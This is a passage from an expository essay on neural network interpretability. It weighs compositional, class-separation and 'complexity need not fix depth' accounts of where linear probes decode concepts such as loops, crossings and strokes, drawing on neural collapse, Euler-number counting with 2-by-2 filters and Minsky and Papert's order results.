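Ho applied it to LeNet-5, an early convolutional network for digits, with three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The network trained for 15 passes through MNIST, and Ho measured the error at the input and output of every layer after each pass. The error generally fell from layer to layer, with no visible break between the convolutional layers, which are supposed to extract features, and the fully connected layers, which are supposed to classify. On test images the error ended below 1.5 per cent, close to the network's own error of 1.2 per cent.

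Over the 15 training passes, the error after the early convolution and pooling layers barely changed, while the error in the final layers fell sharply. If concept scores follow class separation, training should raise the score of a class-related concept most near the output. The improvement also depended on the amount of data, and with only 10,000 training images, the nearest-neighbour error on test images stayed above 2 per cent in every layer.

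The error did not fall smoothly in every network. When Ho added dropout layers, which zero some activations at random to reduce overfitting, the error jumped at each of them and later layers brought it down again. ResNet-20 and ResNet-56, trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, showed similar local jumps, and most of the improvement came in their final layers.

### How tight the classes become

Ho, and Alain and Bengio, measured classes rather than concepts such as loops or strokes. To relate the two, we need to know what a layer looks like once the classes have separated. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) describe this most clearly in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on seven image collections, including MNIST, and kept training long after the networks stopped making errors on the training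 images. They then recorded the last-layer activations of those images.

Papyan and colleagues found that the images of each class drew together until they almost coincided with the class average, as part of a pattern they call neural collapse. The class averages, measured from the average of all images, also approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another, as far apart as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them tends to $-1/(C-1)$. For ten digits, the cosine is $-1/9$ and the angle is about 96 degrees.

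Their measurements cover only the last layer. Parker (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in most earlier layers, typically increasing with depth. Variation within classes shrank almost entirely in the shallower layers, while the angles between class averages kept widening with depth. The network needed only its shallower layers to learn simple datasets. MNIST is one of the simplest image datasets, so we should expect the score for a class-related concept to reach its maximum early.

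Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, found the same dependence on the data. Their separation score is 0 when labels are assigned at random and −1 when classes separate perfectly. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the score improved from the first layer and levelled off at about −0.4 after about five layers. On CIFAR-10, the first five layers brought no improvement and sometimes made the separation worse. They also tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on photographs from Caltech-101, a different collection with different classes. Across 175 layers, the classes never reached the phase of rapid separation. The class-separation view predicts this result, since the network was not trained to separate those classes. Schilling and colleagues, however, attributed it to both the mismatch between the datasets and the difficulty of the photographs.

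Clusters can tighten without the network combining anything. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) gives a proof for networks that only multiply by weights and never zero out negative values. The whole stack of such a network is equivalent to a single layer, so it cannot detect a ring of arcs in the way that the InceptionV1 circuits do. The proof concerns the ratio

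$$D_l = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W^l)}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_B^l)}$$

which is the spread of images around their class averages at layer $l$, divided by the spread of the class averages themselves. Under certain conditions on the trained weights, $D_l$ shrinks by at least a constant factor from each layer to the next. Measurements showed a similar decline in ordinary networks, which do zero out negative values.

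In a purely linear network, however, a linear probe on any layer is also a linear function of the pixels, so no layer can make a concept linearly decodable unless it was already linearly decodable from the image. Tighter clusters in such a network still make a good boundary easier to find and leave more room for error. Nonlinear layers are needed to decode a concept that no flat boundary in pixel space can capture.

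### From ten digits to 1,022 concepts

Suppose a researcher labels every 0, 6, 8 and 9 as having a loop and every other digit as having none. The loop is then a class-defined concept, so anyone who can identify the digit knows its loop label. But a linear probe has to separate the loop digits from the others with a single flat boundary.

This is not always possible, even if every digit is easy to identify. If ten tight clusters are spaced evenly around a circle in a plane, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a ten-way linear probe can identify the class perfectly. But no single line can put every second cluster on one side and the others on the other side.

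The obstacle disappears when the ten cluster centres are affinely independent. Two centres are affinely independent if they differ, three if they do not lie on one line, and four if they do not lie in one plane. Ten centres can be affinely independent only in a space of at least nine dimensions, and the layers of a digit classifier usually have many more.

Call the centres $\mu_0, \dots, \mu_9$, and pick any group of digits. Set a target $t_c = 1$ for each digit in the group and $t_c = -1$ for each digit outside it. We need a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ with

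$$w \cdot \mu_c + b = t_c \qquad \text{for } c = 0, \dots, 9$$

These are ten linear equations. The coefficients in equation $c$ are the entries of $\mu_c$ followed by a 1, and affine independence means exactly that these ten rows are linearly independent. The equations therefore have a solution whatever the targets are. Now suppose that every image of digit $c$ has activations $h$ within a distance $r$ of $\mu_c$. Then

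$$|\,w \cdot h + b - t_c\,| = |\,w \cdot (h - \mu_c)\,| \le \lVert w \rVert\, r$$

so the probe classifies every image correctly as long as $r < 1/\lVert w \rVert$.

The argument does not depend on 0, 6, 8 and 9 having loops, so it applies equally to other groups of digits. Ten digits form $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ groups, or 1,022 without the empty group and the group of all ten. A linear probe can decode every one of these "concepts" perfectly once the clusters are tight enough, though almost none of them corresponds to anything a person would name. A group and its complement share a boundary, so there are 511 different boundaries.

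Under full neural collapse, every group of four digits can be decoded equally easily. If the class averages $\mu_c$ are measured from the overall average and scaled to length one, and $w$ is the sum of the four in the group, then $w \cdot \mu_c$ is $1 - 3/9 = 2/3$ for a digit in the group and $-4/9$ for any other digit. With the boundary halfway between, at $1/9$, the clusters can have a radius of up to 0.34 before the probe can make a mistake. This limit is the same for 0, 6, 8 and 9 as for 1, 2, 5 and 7. For a single digit against the other nine, it is 0.56, so a class stays decodable with looser clusters than a group of four does.

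None of this requires the network to have separated the classes completely, and the class centres are probably affinely independent from the start. The average images of the ten digits are ten points in 784 dimensions, and one would lie in the flat space through the other nine only by coincidence. The clusters are loose in the early layers. As they tighten with depth, the loop score rises, along with the scores of all the other groups.

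### 209 rivals for the loop

This suggests a control experiment that needs little compute. There are 210 ways to choose four digits out of ten, so the loop group can be compared with 209 other groups of the same size. A researcher can label the images by each group, fit the same probe at the same layers, and plot all 210 curves. The control groups have the same balance of positive and negative images as the loop group and the same kind of link to the classes. If the loop group's curve lies in the middle of the others, its rise with depth is typical of any four digits. If the loop group scores highest at some layer, a randomly picked group would have had a 1 in 210 chance of doing so at that layer.

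The rivals need some care. Twenty-four of them share three digits with the loop group, and only 15 share none, so many of the curves will resemble the loop's for reasons that have nothing to do with loops. Some rivals may also have a shared shape of their own, such as a long straight stroke. A lead for the loop group would be ambiguous too, because looped digits have ink in similar places and may already lie close together as raw pixels. The experiment should therefore include the pixels as layer zero and ask whether the loop's lead grows. (Other probe controls deal with other doubts, such as how much a probe can memorise.)

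Labelling loops image by image would test the view more directly. Some people write a 2 with a loop at its foot or close the top of a 4, so the digit alone doesn't determine whether an image contains a loop. Under full collapse, all the 2s sit at the same point, so no probe can distinguish those with loops from those without. Unlike the compositional view, the class-separation view therefore predicts that concepts that vary within a class become harder to decode near the output, however compound they are.

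### Snakes and frequency edges

*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) compares a concept made up of classes with one that is not. The researchers trained copies of ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network, on a tenth of ImageNet. The copies reached about 45 per cent accuracy, which is low for ImageNet. They then fitted linear probes to the copies at several depths.

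For the "snakes" concept, they used images from ImageNet's 17 snake classes and an equal number of random images of other things, with 4,374 images for training the probes and 170 for testing. "High-low frequency" meant a boundary between fine texture and a smooth surface, such as where fur meets a plain background. For this concept, they used the ImageNet photographs that most strongly activated a known set of units in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer, which gave them 362 training images and only 20 test images.

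The snake probes improved steadily from the earliest layer to the output. The high-low frequency probes did best in the middle of the network and worse at both ends. Konz and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the labels. The networks were trained to classify snakes, so images of snakes had to be separable from other images by the last layer, like Alain and Bengio's classes. The networks weren't trained to classify frequency boundaries, and information about those boundaries faded once the network had used it for something else.

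This fits the class-separation view well, but a snake differs from a change of texture in two ways: it is tied to class labels, and it is a more complex concept. Konz and colleagues themselves say in the same paper that the absence of snakes from the earliest layers is reasonable for an abstract concept and agrees with the conventional account. We would need a simple concept defined by class, or a compound one that occurs across classes, to tell the explanations apart.

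The peak in the middle is also weaker evidence than it looks. With only 20 test images, each image changes the score by five percentage points. The researchers also chose photographs that activate units in a fairly early-to-middle layer of another network, so probes in similar layers of ResNet-18 may have had an advantage. They did rule out one simpler possibility, that the probes were just detecting the edges of objects. New probes distinguished high-low frequency images from images chosen with 57 boundary and curve detectors about 75 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the layer.

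They also estimated which of the networks' training images mattered most to each probe. For snakes, these were images with snake-like textures in an early layer and photographs of whole snakes in deeper layers. So a single curve labelled "snakes" may show how well a probe decodes scaly texture at one depth and the animal itself at another. Class separation can explain this, since texture helps to distinguish snakes from other classes. But the result also fits the compositional view, in which a network goes from textures to objects.

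### Concepts that no training class defines

One reply to the class-separation view is that some concepts appear in a certain order although no training label defines them. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) provide an example from outside image classification in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. They tested six vision-language models, two of them versions of the same one. A vision-language model passes a picture through a vision encoder and gives the result to a language model, which answers questions about the picture.

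They rendered street scenes in a driving simulator, in sets of images that matched in everything except one property:

- whether a pedestrian or a traffic barrel was present
- how many there were, from none to four
- which indicator light of a truck was on, or which side of the road a pedestrian was on
- whether a pedestrian or bicycle was heading left or right

For each property and distance, they fitted linear probes on 400 images per variant. For most properties, they tested the probes on 50 images per variant from a simulated town not used to fit them. They rescaled the scores so that 0 is chance and 100 per cent is perfect.

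The concepts became decodable at different depths. Averaged over all image positions, presence was at chance in the first layers of the vision encoder and nearly perfect by its middle or late layers, for objects up to 20 metres away. Counts were good but imperfect in those later layers and improved again in the middle of the language model. In the model Ovis2.5, the score for pedestrians at 10 metres rose from 67.6 to 87.8 per cent over four layers. The truck's indicator was near chance throughout the encoder, then at short range jumped from roughly 10 to 90 per cent within one or two layers of the language model. The pedestrian's direction never became well decodable.

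Because the images in a set match, a probe cannot succeed by recognising the kind of scene. The order can't come from the training classes either, since none was built from these properties. Class separation could still explain part of the result in the language model, which received a question, such as which blinker was on, and had to choose between "left" and "right". Those words work like class labels, so the late jump may show the model separating its possible answers. This explanation does not apply to the vision encoder, which processes the picture without access to the question.

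The order also depends on how one reads the layer. When Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the left and right halves of the image separately, the indicator on a truck 5 metres away was already decodable in the vision encoders of two models, at 85 and 73 per cent, so the information was present but spread over positions. Concepts involving small or distant objects did worse at every depth, so size matters too. These results show that an order can arise without class labels, but not that complexity sets it.

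### What class separation leaves unexplained

The view is strongest as a warning about concepts that researchers define by class. It explains less about how a network separates those classes. To separate 9s from 7s, a network has to detect some difference between them, and the closed loop is an obvious candidate. The network might build loops from strokes because loops help to separate digits. In that case both views would be right, but the rising loop score would be poor evidence that the network builds loops from strokes.

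Class separation also can't account for much of what researchers found in the weights of InceptionV1, where curve detectors feed circle detectors, because "curve" is not an ImageNet class. In the Konz experiment, high-low frequency became easier to decode from the earliest layers to the middle ones, then harder. Pressure to separate classes doesn't predict that rise without some account of what the middle layers do. The role of the first five layers in the CIFAR-10 networks also needs explaining. Schilling and colleagues suggest that these layers carry out preparatory transformations that merge and recombine the classes before separating them, which is compatible with the layers also building features.

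Classes may separate even without labels. Schilling and colleagues trained deep belief networks, which learn to model their input without labels, on MNIST. The ten digits still became more separated over about 30 layers, after which the separation slowly declined. Easily distinguished digits (0, 1 and 6) separated faster than similar ones (4, 7 and 9). Images of the same digit evidently form natural clusters that a network can sharpen without labels. That weakens the claim that training on labels causes the rise, though a loop score defined by digit would still rise along with the clusters. The label-free vision transformers in Dorszewski and colleagues' study are harder to explain, because natural clusters might account for objects becoming prominent near the output but not for colours coming first.

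## The view that a concept's complexity does not fix its layer

The compositional and class-separation views both imply, for different reasons, that the loop score rises with depth. The third view is that a concept's compositional complexity need not determine the first layer from which a probe can decode it, so there may be no general order to explain.

One argument for this view is that simple features appear at almost every depth of trained networks. The other is that a property can take very little computation to detect even if it takes a long sentence to define.

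### Simple features in the last layer

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet and collected 10,000 features from its penultimate layer, just before the class scores. Each feature is a direction with a value for every image. To find these features, they approximated the layer's activations as weighted sums of directions, with no negative weights, using about five times as many directions as the layer has units. When they replaced the activations with these sums, the network's predictions matched its original ones more than 99 per cent of the time.

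They then scored each feature by how early a linear probe can recover it. Write $R_l^2(z)$ for the share of the variation in feature $z$ that a linear function of layer $l$'s activations can predict. For features scaled to a variance of one, the complexity score over $n$ layers is

$$K(z) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} R_l^2(z)$$

In a four-layer network, a feature with $R^2$ values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95 scores 0.075. A feature with values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.95 scores 0.65, because it is hard to predict linearly from most layers.

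The score measures where in the network a feature becomes decodable and how long it stays decodable, not how many parts it has. So "complex features appear late" is true by definition here, and it is more useful to ask which features get which scores.

Fel and colleagues grouped the features into 150 clusters and examined 30 of them closely. The low scores went to colours such as sky and grass, lines, blurred backgrounds and, less expectedly, watermark text. The high scores went to ears and curves, and the highest to whiskers and insect legs. Counting parts would have given a different order, because printed text consists of many strokes in particular arrangements, while a whisker is a single thin line. Fel and colleagues connect the result with the known difficulty vision networks have in following thin paths.

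However, people named the clusters informally after looking at images optimised to excite each one, and Fel and colleagues call this part of the work exploratory. A "curve" feature in the penultimate layer may also be more specific than the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues found in the first five layers of InceptionV1.

The low-scoring features are in the penultimate layer together with the ears and whiskers, so something must carry them there. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to its input:

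$$f_{l+1}(x) = f_l(x) + g_l(f_l(x))$$

The first term is the residual connection, which passes the activations on unchanged, and $g_l$ is the computation the block adds. Fel and colleagues took the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features and compared their values with the activations on each path. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, is high when the same pairs of images have similar activations in both sets being compared. From about block 3 of 16 onwards, the residual path carried nearly all the information about the simple features. The complex features formed gradually on both paths.

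Simple features can survive without residual connections, since Kim and colleagues could decode colours at every layer of two Inception networks that have no such connections. This survival is consistent with the compositional view, which concerns where compound features begin and doesn't require simple ones to disappear. That view would also predict the gradual growth of complex features on the computing path. But the survival of simple features does rule out the idea that each layer has its own level of complexity, with strokes at one depth and objects at another.

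Fel and colleagues also tracked the complexity scores during training. Average complexity rose quickly at first and then levelled off. But among the 1 per cent of features that contributed most to the class scores, complexity fell as training went on, so these features became decodable in earlier layers. Fel and colleagues compare this to sediment settling. This evidence bears more directly on whether a concept has a fixed layer, because a layer fixed by the concept's definition should not change with more training.

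However, Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of features after every pass through the data, so the fall in complexity could mean either that particular features moved to earlier layers or that the network came to rely on different features that were simple from the start. Their score also assumes that each layer makes every feature as linearly decodable as it can. If a layer stores a feature in some other form for later use, the score overstates the feature's complexity. They acknowledge that this assumption clearly fails early in training.

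### The same edge filters from layer 1 to layer 12

Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson found line crossings in the higher layers of VGG16, which seemed to support an order from simple to compound. In their companion paper, *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018) put more emphasis on what layers have in common. They analysed more than a thousand convolutional networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and again looked for the primary circle of edge filters among the 3 by 3 grids of weights. They report finding it across networks and depths, and at various stages of training.

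The details are less uniform than that summary:

| Network | Where they found the circle of edge filters |
|---|---|
| MNIST, two convolutional layers | Clear in layer 1, very weak in layer 2 |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale | Not significant in layer 1 after full training, present in layer 2 |
| CIFAR-10 in colour | Present in both layers |
| VGG16, 13 convolutional layers | The dominant structure in layers 2 to 12, but not in layer 13 |

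VGG16's first layer has only 192 of these small grids. According to this paper, that is too few to show any structure, although the other paper reported a circle there. On MNIST, the circle in the second layer was weak, and finding it required discarding nine tenths of the grids.

The last layer of VGG16 has a different dominant loop, one that mixes edges with lines and less familiar patterns. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson found the same loop dominating VGG19 as early as layer 5, even though VGG19 is only slightly deeper, has nearly the same design, and was trained on the same images.

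The recurring circle shows that networks repeat one operation, finding where something changes from one position to the next, at nearly every depth. It does not show that deep layers detect edges in the photograph, because this evidence concerns weights, and the objection to reading VGG16's crossings as crossings in the photograph applies here too. The kind of filter in a layer is therefore weaker evidence of the kind of concept the layer represents.

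The edge filters do seem to help. When Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson fixed the first layer of an MNIST network to an ideal circle of edge filters, the network classified 28 per cent of house numbers correctly, compared with 11 per cent for an ordinary network and 12 per cent for one with a fixed random first layer. All three scores are poor (guessing gets about 10 per cent), so this is modest evidence for the edge filters, and the comparison doesn't test the effect of depth.

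### Boundaries and distance in a vision transformer

Depth, the distance from the camera to each part of a scene, is a more complex concept than an edge, because judging it from one photograph requires perspective, overlap and the relative sizes of objects. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, tested at which layer depth becomes decodable in ViT-B/16, a 12-block vision transformer trained only to classify ImageNet images.

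The network divides an image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. At every layer, Sanghavi fitted one linear probe to predict whether a patch touches a boundary that most human annotators had marked, and another to predict the patch's average distance in photographs of rooms. The boundary probe is scored by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.34 for guessing, because about 34% of test patches touch a boundary.

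| Layer | Boundary score | Average error in distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the first block) | 0.456 | 1.13 m |
| 3 | 0.817 | 1.08 m |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.875 m |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.878 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.875 m |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.99 m |

In a copy of the network with random weights, the boundary score stayed near 0.60 from layer 3 onwards and the distance error near 1.1 metres. Training therefore accounts for the gains in the middle layers. By layer 12, the trained network's boundary score had fallen almost to the random copy's level, and it had lost much of its advantage in distance error.

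Sanghavi concludes that boundaries peak at layers 5 and 6 and distance at layer 8, two or three layers later, and calls this a spatial hierarchy. The figures don't support a gap of that size, because the distance error is the same at layers 5 and 8 to four decimal places in the paper's units. Distance is therefore already at its best when boundaries are. Boundaries do come near their best earlier, with 96 per cent of their total gain made by layer 3, when distance has made only 20 per cent. Distance reaches 95 per cent at layer 4, where the error is 0.89 metres. A concept that needs evidence from the whole image therefore follows a local one by about one layer out of twelve if onset means coming near the best score, and by none if it means reaching it.

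Sanghavi also tried ablation. Let $w$ be the distance probe's weights, $b$ its offset and $\hat{w}$ the direction of $w$ scaled to length one. The ablation removes that direction from the activations $h$ of each patch:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

At layer 5, the probe's error rose from 0.875 to 2.29 metres. Across the layers, the rise was between 49 and 165 per cent, while the paper puts the effect of removing a random direction below 1 per cent. (Its own table shows about 9 per cent for random directions at layer 0.)

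The contrast follows almost entirely from the algebra. Since $(h \cdot \hat{w})\|w\| = w \cdot h$, the ablated activations satisfy $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every patch. The probe then predicts the same distance, $b$, for every patch, and its error only measures how far that constant is from the true distances. A random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to $w$, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$, so removing it was bound to change little. Sanghavi acknowledges that the experiment shows that the direction matters to the probe, not that the network uses distance to classify images. The experiment also leaves open whether a new probe, fitted after the ablation, could recover distance from other directions.

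A further experiment swapped only the distance component between pairs of images with very different distances, then measured how much the outputs of probes in later layers changed. After a swap at layer 8, the probe output at layer 9 moved by 76 per cent of the full effect and at layer 12 by 18 per cent. After a swap at layer 1, the probe output at layer 2 moved by 12 per cent. Sanghavi takes the decay to mean that the network partly recomputes distance at each layer instead of passing it along, as the ResNet50 does with colours.

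The probes themselves could cause some of the decay. If the layer-9 probe uses a somewhat different direction from the layer-8 probe, it will detect only part of a swap that the residual connection has carried forward intact. Whichever explanation is right, distance and boundaries are each decodable across a range of middle layers in this network, rather than at a single layer, and then fade.

### Counting holes with 2 by 2 patches

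Loops in a clean black-and-white digit can be detected without detecting curves, although a loop sounds like a compound concept. InceptionV1's small circle detectors, by contrast, need curved pieces in the right places around a centre, which seems to require at least one layer for the pieces and another for their arrangement.

Turn every pixel into ink or blank by applying a threshold. Two ink pixels belong to the same piece if they touch at a side or a corner. A hole is a blank region that the ink cuts off from the outside, where blank pixels connect only through their sides. The Euler number of the image is the number of pieces minus the number of holes:

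$$E = C - H$$

A digit written in one connected piece has $C = 1$, so the number of holes is $H = 1 - E$. A 3 has no holes, a 9 with a closed top has one, and an 8 has two.

*Local Properties of Binary Images in Two Dimensions* (Gray, 1971) showed that the Euler number, like area and perimeter, is "locally countable", meaning that one can compute it by adding up contributions from small neighbourhoods, without tracing any outline. *A novel bit-quad-based Euler number computing algorithm* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2015) derives such a count from graph theory, and the following version uses the same graph.

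Start with the ink pixels as separate dots, $v$ of them, so that there are $v$ pieces and no holes. Draw the links between touching pixels one at a time. A new link either joins two pieces, which lowers $C$ by one, or closes a ring, which raises $H$ by one. Either way, $C - H$ falls by one. Some of these rings are just tiny triangles of three touching pixels, which should not count as holes. Filling in a triangle removes a hole and raises $C - H$ by one. With $e$ links and $s$ filled triangles, the result is

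$$E = v - e + s$$

Each solid 2 by 2 block of ink pixels gets only one of its two diagonals, so the links do not cross and the block contains two triangles.

We can slide a 2 by 2 window over the image, including its blank margin, and divide $v$, $e$ and $s$ among the windows. Each pixel lies in four windows and counts as a quarter in each. Each horizontal or vertical link lies in two windows and counts as a half in each. Each diagonal link or triangle lies in one window and counts in full.

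| Ink in the window | Pixels | Links | Triangles | Contribution to $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One pixel | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Two side by side | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two on a diagonal | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Three | 3/4 | 2 | 1 | −1/4 |
| Four | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Write $Q_1$ for the number of windows with exactly one ink pixel, $Q_3$ for the number with three, and $Q_D$ for the number with two on a diagonal. Adding up the last column gives

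$$E = \frac{Q_1 - Q_3 - 2Q_D}{4}, \qquad H = 1 - E$$

where the formula for $H$ holds for figures in one piece. Small figures that one can check by hand confirm it:

| Figure | $Q_1$ | $Q_3$ | $Q_D$ | $E$ | Holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid 3 by 3 square | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 by 3 ring with a blank centre | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two such rings sharing a side, like an 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
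| Four pixels above, below, left and right of a blank one | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

This works for a geometric reason. A window with one ink pixel marks an outward corner of the ink, and a window with three marks an inward corner. Each corner is a quarter turn, so a full trip around an outer edge passes four more outward corners than inward ones. Around the edge of a hole, there are four more inward corners than outward ones. Subtracting the inward corners from the outward corners across the whole picture and dividing by four therefore gives the number of outer edges minus the number of holes, without identifying which corner belongs to which edge.

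The pixels of the figure in the last row touch only at their corners, which is why the formula needs the diagonal term. If pixels had to share a side to belong to the same piece, the figure would be four separate dots with no hole. The diagonal term would then change sign, as Landini (2014) notes in *Euler.ijm*, a short script for the image program ImageJ, and the formula would give $E = 4$.

### One layer and a linear readout

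A convolutional layer can do this counting with ten 2-by-2 filters, four for the single pixels, four for the triples and two for the diagonals. The filter for a pattern with $k$ ink pixels has a weight of 1 on each cell that should hold ink, a weight of −1 on each cell that should be blank, and an offset of $1 - k$. An exact match gives a total of $k + 1 - k = 1$, and each wrong cell lowers the total by 1. The layer then replaces negative totals with zero, so each activation map contains a 1 wherever its pattern occurs and a 0 everywhere else.

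A linear probe on those ten maps can compute $H$ exactly. It gives every position a weight of −1/4 in the four single-pixel maps, 1/4 in the four triple maps and 1/2 in the two diagonal maps, and adds an offset of 1. Any threshold between 0 and 1 then turns the output into a yes-or-no answer to "contains a loop". Although a 28 by 28 image has 729 windows, the filters need only 50 parameters in total, and the probe needs only three distinct weights and an offset. Loops are thus linearly decodable from a first layer whose units see four pixels each, too few to contain any loop.

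Yao and colleagues showed that two patterns are enough to compute the Euler number, so even ten filters are more than necessary. The Euler number is the number of windows in which only the bottom-right pixel is ink, minus the number in which the top-left pixel is blank and the top-right and bottom-left pixels are ink. In the second pattern, the bottom-right pixel can be ink or blank. Each pattern occurs once in the 3 by 3 ring, so the ring's Euler number is 0.

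The weights don't need to be specially chosen either. On black-and-white images, a layer with enough random filters with random offsets would do, because a linear readout could combine them into the ten detectors. A probe might therefore decode loops from the first layer of an untrained network.

This proves that a network can work this way, but trained networks need not do so. Training on digit labels rewards predicting the correct digit, and an exact hole count is useful for that but not necessary. The grey pixels at the edges of MNIST strokes prevent exact matches unless an earlier step sharpens them, and ordinary max pooling can merge two matches on a slanting stroke into one. The probe would also have to learn the balanced weights from a few thousand examples, when it might already score well using rougher cues, such as where a 9 usually has ink.

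Networks can sometimes learn the Euler number when it is the target. *Predicting Euler Characteristics and Constructing Topological Structure Using Machine Learning Techniques* (2026) describes convolutional networks that turn a picture into a pattern of magnetic spins whose skyrmion number, a count of how often the spins wrap around, should match the picture's Euler number. After training on a single image of a circle, some of the networks gave the right number for all ten test shapes and others did not. Networks with more parameters trained more reliably. The task uses a known mathematical link between the two numbers, so it is a more favorable setting for learning the Euler number than training a classifier only on digit labels.

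Minsky and Papert, who studied such properties in simple pattern recognisers, were wary of results of this kind. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), they remark that recognising figures by adding up small tests often has "the character of a 'trick'" and that one cannot generalise freely from it. A slight change in the definition of the pattern can make the method fail.

### Where the count fails

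One such change is to drop the assumption that the digit is in one piece. A scanned 0 with a stray speck beside it has two pieces and one hole, so $E = 1$ and the formula gives zero holes. A 5 whose top bar is detached has two pieces and no holes, and the formula gives −1.

Choosing a better set of small patterns does not solve this problem. Minsky and Papert define the order of a property as the smallest $k$ for which one can decide it by adding up weighted yes-or-no tests, each on at most $k$ pixels, and comparing the total with a threshold. Convexity has order 3 at most, because one can check pairs of ink pixels for a blank midpoint. They proved that connectedness, which asks whether a figure is in one piece, has no finite order, since the tests have to cover more pixels as the frame grows. They considered the same almost certain for "contains a hole" when the figure may have any number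 of pieces. Because of Euler's relation, small tests are enough to compute the number of pieces minus the number of holes, but computing either number alone still takes large tests.

Vilfan (1972), in *The Complexity of Finite Functions*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, found a matching limit for pattern counts. Topological properties are those that survive stretching and bending. If a network counts how often every possible pattern of a given size occurs in an image, the only topological properties those counts determine are functions of the Euler number. This holds for any pattern size, so larger filters do not help a network that only counts their detections to compute other topological properties.

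How hard it is to detect a closed loop depends on which images are considered, even though the definition of "contains a closed loop" has the same number of parts in each case. One layer is enough if every figure is in one piece. Among all black-and-white images, no fixed set of small tests can determine whether an image contains a closed loop.

### Strokes, crossings and loops in three orders

The common account ranks strokes below crossings and crossings below loops. Three concepts, defined for black-and-white images with pen lines one pixel wide, show how much this ranking depends on one idea of complexity. A stroke is a horizontal run of at least five ink pixels. A crossing is a place where a horizontal and a vertical line pass through each other like a plus sign. An image contains a loop if its figure is in one piece and has at least one hole.

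The stroke has one straight segment, the crossing has two and a square loop has four. This order matches the common account, but it depends on what counts as a part. If each movement of the pen is a part, the loop has only one, because a writer can draw it without lifting the pen.

Ranking concepts by spatial extent gives another order. A crossing fits into 3 by 3 pixels and the stroke needs five in a row, while a loop varies in size with the handwriting and can fill most of the 20 by 20 box in a large 0. This order is also somewhat ambiguous, because the extent of a thing can differ from the extent of the measurements that detect it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Area, Perimeter & Euler Number in Continuous Gray-level Images* ranks three measurements by how many neighbouring cells each must examine at a time. Area needs single cells, perimeter needs pairs, and the Euler number needs the three cells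 that meet at a corner (on a grid where three do meet, such as a hexagonal one). By that standard, counting holes is barely harder than measuring an outline.

The number of layers gives a third order. Suppose a network has only 2 by 2 filters and no pooling, and ask after how many layers a linear readout can decode each concept. Loops need one layer, as the ten filters show. One layer isn't enough for crossings, and these two figures show why:

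```
. . # . .        # # #
. . # . .        . # .
# # # # #        . # .
. . # . .        . # .
. . # . .        # # #
```

The plus sign contains a crossing and the capital I does not, yet every 2 by 2 pattern occurs equally often in both. Each figure has eight windows with one ink pixel, two for each position of the pixel, and four windows with three ink pixels, one for each position of the blank. Each also has eight windows with two ink pixels side by side, two for each position of the pair. The I has the same corners and ends as the plus sign but in different places, much as in the test that Fukushima's letter A suggested, so counting the patterns cannot distinguish the two figures.

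Minsky and Papert proved that weighting some positions more than others does not help a probe if the figure can appear anywhere. If a set of weights works for every position of the figure, the average of those weights over all shifts also works, and that average weights all positions equally. With equal weights, the plus sign and the I get the same score. The proof assumes a frame whose opposite edges join up. MNIST digits are also centred, so a real probe can use position to some extent.

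Two layers are enough to detect a crossing. A second-layer unit can take input from the four three-pixel detectors and fire only if they have matched at the four positions around one centre. This unit combines corners into a crossing, just as the compositional view describes.

The stroke, a horizontal run of five pixels, needs the most layers. The plus sign contains one and the I does not, but one layer again fails to separate them. Wider windows also fail until they span the whole run. For example, a pair of separate bars 3 and 5 pixels long produces the same count of every pattern up to 4 pixels wide as a pair of bars that are both 4 pixels long. With 2 by 2 filters, layer 4 is the first whose units cover five pixels in a row.

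| Concept | Straight parts | Extent | Layers of 2 by 2 filters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stroke of five pixels | 1 | 5 pixels | 4 |
| Crossing | 2 | 3 pixels | 2 |
| Loop, in a one-piece figure | 4 | Size of the loop, up to about 20 pixels | 1 |

The order by layers is the exact reverse of the order by parts, and the order by extent matches neither. A defender of the common account could object that the five-pixel stroke is an unfair choice, since "stroke" usually means any short piece of line, which a single small filter can detect. That is a fair point, but it makes the ranking depend on how long a stroke has to be, which the everyday name does not specify. The whiskers in the ResNet50 study raise the same issue, because a short piece of a whisker looks like any other line, and only a longer stretch shows that the line continues.

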